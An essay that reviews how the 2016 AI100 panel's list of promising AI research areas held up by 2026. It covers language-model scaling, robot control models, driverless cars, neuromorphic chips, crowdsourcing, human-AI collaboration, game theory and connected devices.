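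A well-read panel could have concluded from this work that bigger language models trained on more text would predict text better, and that pretraining would spread from images to language. It had much less reason to expect that better prediction would enable models to do arithmetic or write programs. Dai and Le used pretraining to improve one classifier at a time, and Jozefowicz and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text. An early hint that learning to predict text could produce other abilities came in April 2017, when OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable, although they hadn't trained it to.

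The panel's best defence is that its first two areas included most of the ingredients of scaling, though not the idea that made them important, which is that a larger model might gain abilities that a smaller one lacked. In the Overview, the panel wrote that neural networks "can now be trained with huge data sets and large-scale computing", but its concern was how algorithms could cope with so much data. It also expected end-to-end deep learning to run into "inevitable limitations", which suggests that it was not counting on larger models.

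The list also left out two fields that already existed. Generative models, which produce new images or sounds, had been an active subject since Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced a method in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They deserved an entry on a list of what was drawing attention. The case for including research on the safety of advanced AI is less clear. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a technical agenda that June, but few people worked on the subject, and the panel could fairly leave it off a list of popular ones. In its policy advice, the panel asked for more research on fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society.

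### How later panels explained the change

The second panel, in 2021, was better placed, since GPT-3 had been out for more than a year. AI100 noted in the report's preface that its members had an "insider's" perspective because they build AI systems or study their effects for a living. They wrote in *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* that the field had advanced in "almost all its standard sub-areas", and named vision, speech, language, image and video generation, multi-agent systems, planning, decision-making and robotics.

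The 2021 panel included image generation, which was missing in 2016, and planning, which the 2016 panel had listed as a fading field. It also discussed pretrained language models, under language, and noted that large-scale data and computing had powered recent advances. In its summary, though, the panel singled out generative adversarial networks, the pairs of competing networks introduced in 2014, as the breakthrough. Brown University (2021), where the panel's chair, Michael Littman, worked, illustrated AI's place in daily life with film recommendations and help with medical diagnosis, which are separate applications of the kind the 2016 panel had in mind. ChatGPT, which made a general-purpose model familiar to the public, appeared fourteen months later.

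The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Its panel credited scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the previous five years. According to Smith's list of the findings, the panel also concluded that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. Smith's list includes mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields that people had believed were beyond AI's reach. Wooldridge closed a talk on the report by asking why AI insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go, according to the announcement in Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026).

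The omission may be partly due to how experts survey their field. The first two panels reviewed AI by sub-area, each with its own specialists, problems and benchmarks. Scaling improved several sub-areas at the same time, including translation, programming and question answering, so experts who review each one separately can treat these improvements as separate successes and miss their common cause.

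According to Constantin, new high-quality data are running short, compute for the most advanced models costs too much, and the 2026 panel expects a shift to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time.

The scaling formula shows why data are a serious constraint. Under the corrected fit, halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes almost seven times as many tokens. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, three halvings would take about 400 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the whole stock of public human text at around 300 trillion. Repeating data helps for a few passes, and models can generate some training text, but ordinary pretraining can't keep following the same scaling curve for long on human text alone.

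This does not mean that progress is slowing, although the headline on Constantin's article was that scaling is "running out of road". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

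These results are compatible with the panel's view, because METR measures what models can do and the panel wrote about where the gains come from. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use compute, so developers can keep scaling up compute while fresh text runs low. METR's figures count against the idea that limits on data have already slowed AI down, at least in software. They are weaker evidence about work whose results are hard to check. METR found improvement there too, but the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which also suit reinforcement learning best.

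## Robotics, connected devices, neuromorphic chips, crowdsourcing, collaboration and game theory

The 2016 panel was right to name the shortage of data as a main obstacle in robotics. Language models could learn from text already on the web, but no comparable store of recordings exists for the movements of a robot arm. Researchers have since got round part of the problem by building robot controllers out of language models.

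### Robotics

The AI100 panel wrote that robot navigation, "at least in static environments, is largely solved", and named object handling as a topic of current interest. Many groups working on object handling now take a model trained on pictures and text from the web and train it further to output movements. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first of these vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works from the field.

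Such a model receives camera images, a written instruction and, usually, the robot's current joint positions. RT-2 divided each direction of movement into numbered intervals and treated the numbers as words, so the network could output a movement as it would a sentence. This needed almost no change to the language model, but the largest version produced only one to three movements a second.

Newer systems, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, attach a second, smaller network that produces a short sequence of movements at once. To train it, developers mix a recorded sequence A with random noise ε to get x = τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. In use, the system starts from pure noise and takes a few small steps in the predicted direction. π0 produces a sequence in 73 milliseconds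 and can send a robot up to 50 commands a second.

Pretraining supplies information about objects and words, but most data on movement still has to come from robots. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which people produced by steering the arms remotely. Nvidia added 20,000 hours of first-person video of people to the training data for a recent model. In experiments with a later model, π0.5, data from other robots and homes considerably improved success in new homes. Mixing web data into the later training mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

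The panel's hope for reinforcement learning has come true, but at a later stage of training than the panel suggested. In 2025, Physical Intelligence let a model practise folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, while experts stepped in to correct it. A second network estimated how well each attempt was going, and the model learned which actions had turned out better than expected. On the hardest of these tasks, the model completed more than twice as many jobs per hour and failed roughly half as often, according to Kadam and Parsa. Having experts step in is also one answer to the panel's worry about robots that harm themselves or others while experimenting. But the model had learned from human demonstrations first, so reinforcement learning did not remove the need for them.

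### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

*π0.5* (2025) describes tests in three kitchens and three bedrooms, all in real homes that were not in the training data. The robots consistently managed chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, for which the company had collected no laundry data. Human operators of a smaller robot had often approached the cloth at a tilt, but the model used a vertical grasp, which suits the larger arms better. It got about as far as ten experienced operators did on their first attempts with the same arms. In both papers, the company tested its own models on tasks it chose.

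In an outside test reported in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to a two-armed robot without any network trained for robot control. The model received images, commanded a small movement of the gripper, and then received new images. The researchers tried five tasks, with five attempts each way.

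| Task | Successes without a demonstration | Successes after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 | 5 |
| Grasp a large mango next to a peach | 0 | 3 |
| Insert a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 | 4 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 | 5 |
| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 | 3 |
| Total out of 25 | 10 | 20 |

The figures for single tasks are rough because there were so few attempts. Still, a general model gained some control of a robot after one demonstration, which is very different from the "unique construction" that the panel thought each application needed. On a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the model succeeded 76% of the time with demonstrations in its prompt, more than any specialised robot model in the comparison.

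Its weaknesses were physical. In one simulated task, it opened a drawer that then blocked its way to the bowl it was supposed to put inside. Zhou and colleagues built 36 simulated scenes that require precise turning and placing, where its success rate was 11% without demonstrations and 50% with them. It was also very slow, averaging 28 minutes per attempt in one set of simulated tasks.

Robots seem to perform tasks better after a demonstration than after written instructions. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, reports that a model from the company Skild scored 66% on unfamiliar tasks after watching a video demonstration, against 9% for a version that received only written instructions. Skild designed the measure, and Benaich invests in robotics companies.

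High scores on robot benchmarks can be misleading. OpenVLA and π0 both succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. When testers moved the objects slightly, both fell to 0%, and π0.5 succeeded only 38% of the time on one group of tasks. Kadam and Parsa also describe a study in which many models largely ignored the instruction and had apparently memorised where the objects were.

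The AI Index's 12% success rate on household tasks comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 activities in simulated homes, as Stanford HAI explains later in the report, although the summary calls them real tasks. The best team in the benchmark's 2025 competition fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and met about a quarter of the goals. Newer models may well do better, but the result fits the panel's prediction that the cost and limits of machinery would restrict robots to "narrowly defined applications for the foreseeable future". Even a humanoid that spent 11 months at a BMW factory had the narrow job of loading parts.

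### Driverless cars

The same Overview predicted that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace". Ten years later, it is commonplace in some cities. Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported in September that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had reached 14 cities. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 357,000 a week, a quarter more than in late 2025. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided roughly 11 million driverless rides in 2025.

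The panel also expected cars to become better drivers than people. Waymo's own figures up to September 2025 support this. They show 8 crashes with injuries between its cars and other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 198 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Stanford HAI points out that the services mostly operate in good weather and that people can take over remotely. The panel's prediction that traffic jams would become obsolete looks much worse, since Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger.

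Robotics has so far gained more from the main advances in AI than it has contributed to them. The panel correctly predicted the field's direction and its obstacles, though "soon" was optimistic for self-driving cars. It also correctly expected reinforcement learning to play a role, but did not foresee that a model trained on web pages would become the starting point for controlling a robot arm.

### Neuromorphic computing

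In an ordinary computer, data moves between memory and processor, which takes time and energy. Most neuromorphic chips store the connection strengths next to the artificial neurons that use them. The neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing signals. A neuron adds up incoming spikes and fires when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and each spike adds 0.4, the third spike makes the neuron fire, and the total returns to zero. A neuron that receives no spikes has almost nothing to compute, so the chip uses little power when few spikes are arriving.

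The AI100 panel cited IBM's TrueNorth chip in a footnote. Merolla, Arthur and colleagues (2014) designed it with a million neurons and 256 million connections, and it used about 63 milliwatts while detecting objects in video. Intel followed with Loihi, whose connections can change while the chip is running, and then Loihi 2 in 2021. In 2024, Intel combined 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a research machine called Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections. GPT-3 had more parameters than Hala Point has connections.

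The panel's "larger wave" came on other hardware. Developers train and run language models mostly on graphics processors and on tensor chips such as Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which has a grid of 65,536 small multipliers. Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next, so the chip fetches each one once and uses it many times. On Google's workloads, it was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processors and graphics chips of its time. The chip was built for neural networks, but it has separate memory and sends no spikes. Google announced it in May 2016, four months before the panel's report.

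Large matrix multiplications suit such chips because a parameter, once fetched, can be used for many tokens or users. This reduces the data moved per calculation, which is also the aim of neuromorphic designs. Spiking networks are also harder to train. Backpropagation needs to know how a small change in a parameter affects the output, but a small change usually doesn't affect whether a neuron fires. Researchers get around this by replacing the sudden jump with a smooth curve during training, but spiking networks started well behind conventional ones, which already had a training method that worked.

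Neuromorphic chips can use less energy than conventional hardware, depending on the task. In *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi*, Davies, Wild and colleagues (2021) reviewed results from Intel's Loihi chip and found little or no benefit for conventional deep networks. But for some networks that use feedback and the precise timing of spikes, Loihi needed orders of magnitude less energy and time than conventional hardware. These results are promising for sensors and small robots that must react quickly on battery power.

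Newer work has tried to bring the advantage to standard AI. IBM's NorthPole chip drops the spikes but keeps memory beside the processors. Modha, Akopyan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, found that it classified 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics chip made with a comparable process. Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. In early results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics chip, using half the energy. The model is tiny by current standards, and nobody has trained a leading language model on neuromorphic hardware.

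Neuromorphic computing therefore fails on all three questions. The panel hedged its forecast, but a reader in 2016 would have expected these chips to be in ordinary use by now. Instead, they are used mainly for research. The panel was right that hardware would determine how far neural networks could go, but it picked the wrong kind of hardware.

### Crowdsourcing and human computation

The ImageNet dataset shows why crowdsourcing belonged on the list. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team searched the web for pictures of thousands of concepts, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each picture showed. Several people judged each image, and harder categories such as "Burmese cat" required more votes than easier ones such as "cat". The collection eventually grew to about 14 million images, far more than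 a research group could have labelled by itself.

The panel's best-known example of crowdsourcing was Wikipedia, which became training data for language models. Paid workers later ranked the models' answers for RLHF. Few areas on the list contributed as much to the decade's advances as crowdsourcing, although much of its contribution was labour rather than new research on crowdsourcing itself.

Language models now do some of the labelling. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers sort tweets and news articles by features such as topic and relevance. Measured against trained assistants' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. Crowd workers use language models too. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*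 (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers they hired to summarise texts had used one.

The labels can be accurate on average and still be unsafe for some uses. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about one in three conclusions differed from those that human labels supported. A model's errors can be systematic, so a small bias towards one group of texts can create or hide a difference between groups. Researchers still need some human labels to detect this.

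Robotics shows both developments. One group trained a small robot model, SmolVLA, on 22,900 recordings from 481 data sets that hobbyists and researchers had shared. Another used a vision-language model to label about 130 hours of video for training robots to find objects, a job that would once have gone to a crowd. The panel wrote that researchers were exploring how best to divide tasks between people and machines "based on their differing capabilities and costs". It described the question well but did not indicate how quickly the machines' share of the work would grow.

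### Collaborative systems

The panel hoped that people and AI would make up for each other's weaknesses. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined whether they do in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They took 370 comparisons from these experiments and expressed each difference in standard deviations.

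Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 on average. Working together improved on the people's results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, because people could not tell when to overrule the AI.

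In most of these experiments, a person saw an AI's suggestion and then made a decision, such as how to classify an image. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something. Combinations of people and AI looked better in those, but the gain was too uncertain to rely on. The experiments also came before today's agents, which carry out long tasks while people supervise. According to Benaich, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the measured work on developing the company's models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, while researchers set the tasks and supervised. A program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lets an agent edit training code overnight, run five-minute experiments and keep the changes that help.

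Neither example compares the supervised agent with one working alone, so they show how common this arrangement has become but not how much the supervisor adds. Stanford HAI notes that most benchmarks also leave people out. Accuracy is only one reason to keep a person involved. Someone also has to set the goals and take responsibility for the result.

The panel was right that people would work with AI much more, but the formal models of collaboration it described contributed little to this change. Assistants became useful for joint work mainly because language models improved and people could instruct them in ordinary words.

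### Algorithmic game theory and computational social choice

The panel cited poker as its example of recent progress in game theory and singled out "no-regret learning". A program using this method keeps a record of how much better each possible action would have done than the one it chose. Suppose it plays rock against paper and loses a point. Paper would have drawn, so its regret for paper is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret for scissors is 2. In the next round, it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If two programs keep doing this in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy. Poker programs apply the method separately to every situation they distinguish in the game.

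The panel had picked the right method for the problem. Four months after the report, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, although the equilibrium guarantee does not extend to that many players. Pluribus's basic strategy took eight days to compute on one server without graphics chips.

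That method has had little direct use in mainstream AI. Meta's Cicero, which in 2022 played the negotiation game Diplomacy at the level of strong human players, combined a language model with a relative of no-regret learning, but developers don't normally train language models this way. The poker work had more influence through a broader lesson, the value of searching for a better move during play. Both programs did this, and Brown said in a 2024 talk that 20 seconds of search helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. He had by then joined OpenAI, where he worked on its first reasoning model, o1. But the reinforcement learning that makes such extra computation useful in language models came from other research.

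The panel's other topics in this entry mostly led to applications outside AI's main advances. One example is the auction the United States was running in 2016 to buy channels from television stations and sell the frequencies to mobile phone companies. Panel member Kevin Leyton-Brown and his colleagues wrote the software that checked whether the remaining stations would fit into fewer channels. Buyers paid $19.8 billion, and the auction was a substantial success for the research area.

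### Internet of Things

The panel suggested that AI could help with the incompatible protocols of connected devices, which it called a "Tower of Babel". Manufacturers instead agreed on a common standard, Matter, which Amazon, Apple, Google and the industry group now known as the Connectivity Standards Alliance began developing in 2019 and released in October 2022. Matter defines types of device and the commands each must accept, so Matter lamps from different makers respond to the same command to switch on. It sends these commands over ordinary internet protocols and does not use machine learning.

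Matter has not removed every incompatibility. It launched without support for cameras, which arrived only in November 2025, and many special features still require the manufacturer's own app. AI helps with a different task, turning spoken requests into the right commands. The area as a whole contributed little to the main advances in AI, which relied mostly on training data from the web rather than from household sensors. Developers of language models later had a similar problem connecting models to calendars, databases and other software. They also solved it with a standard, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google adopted the following year.
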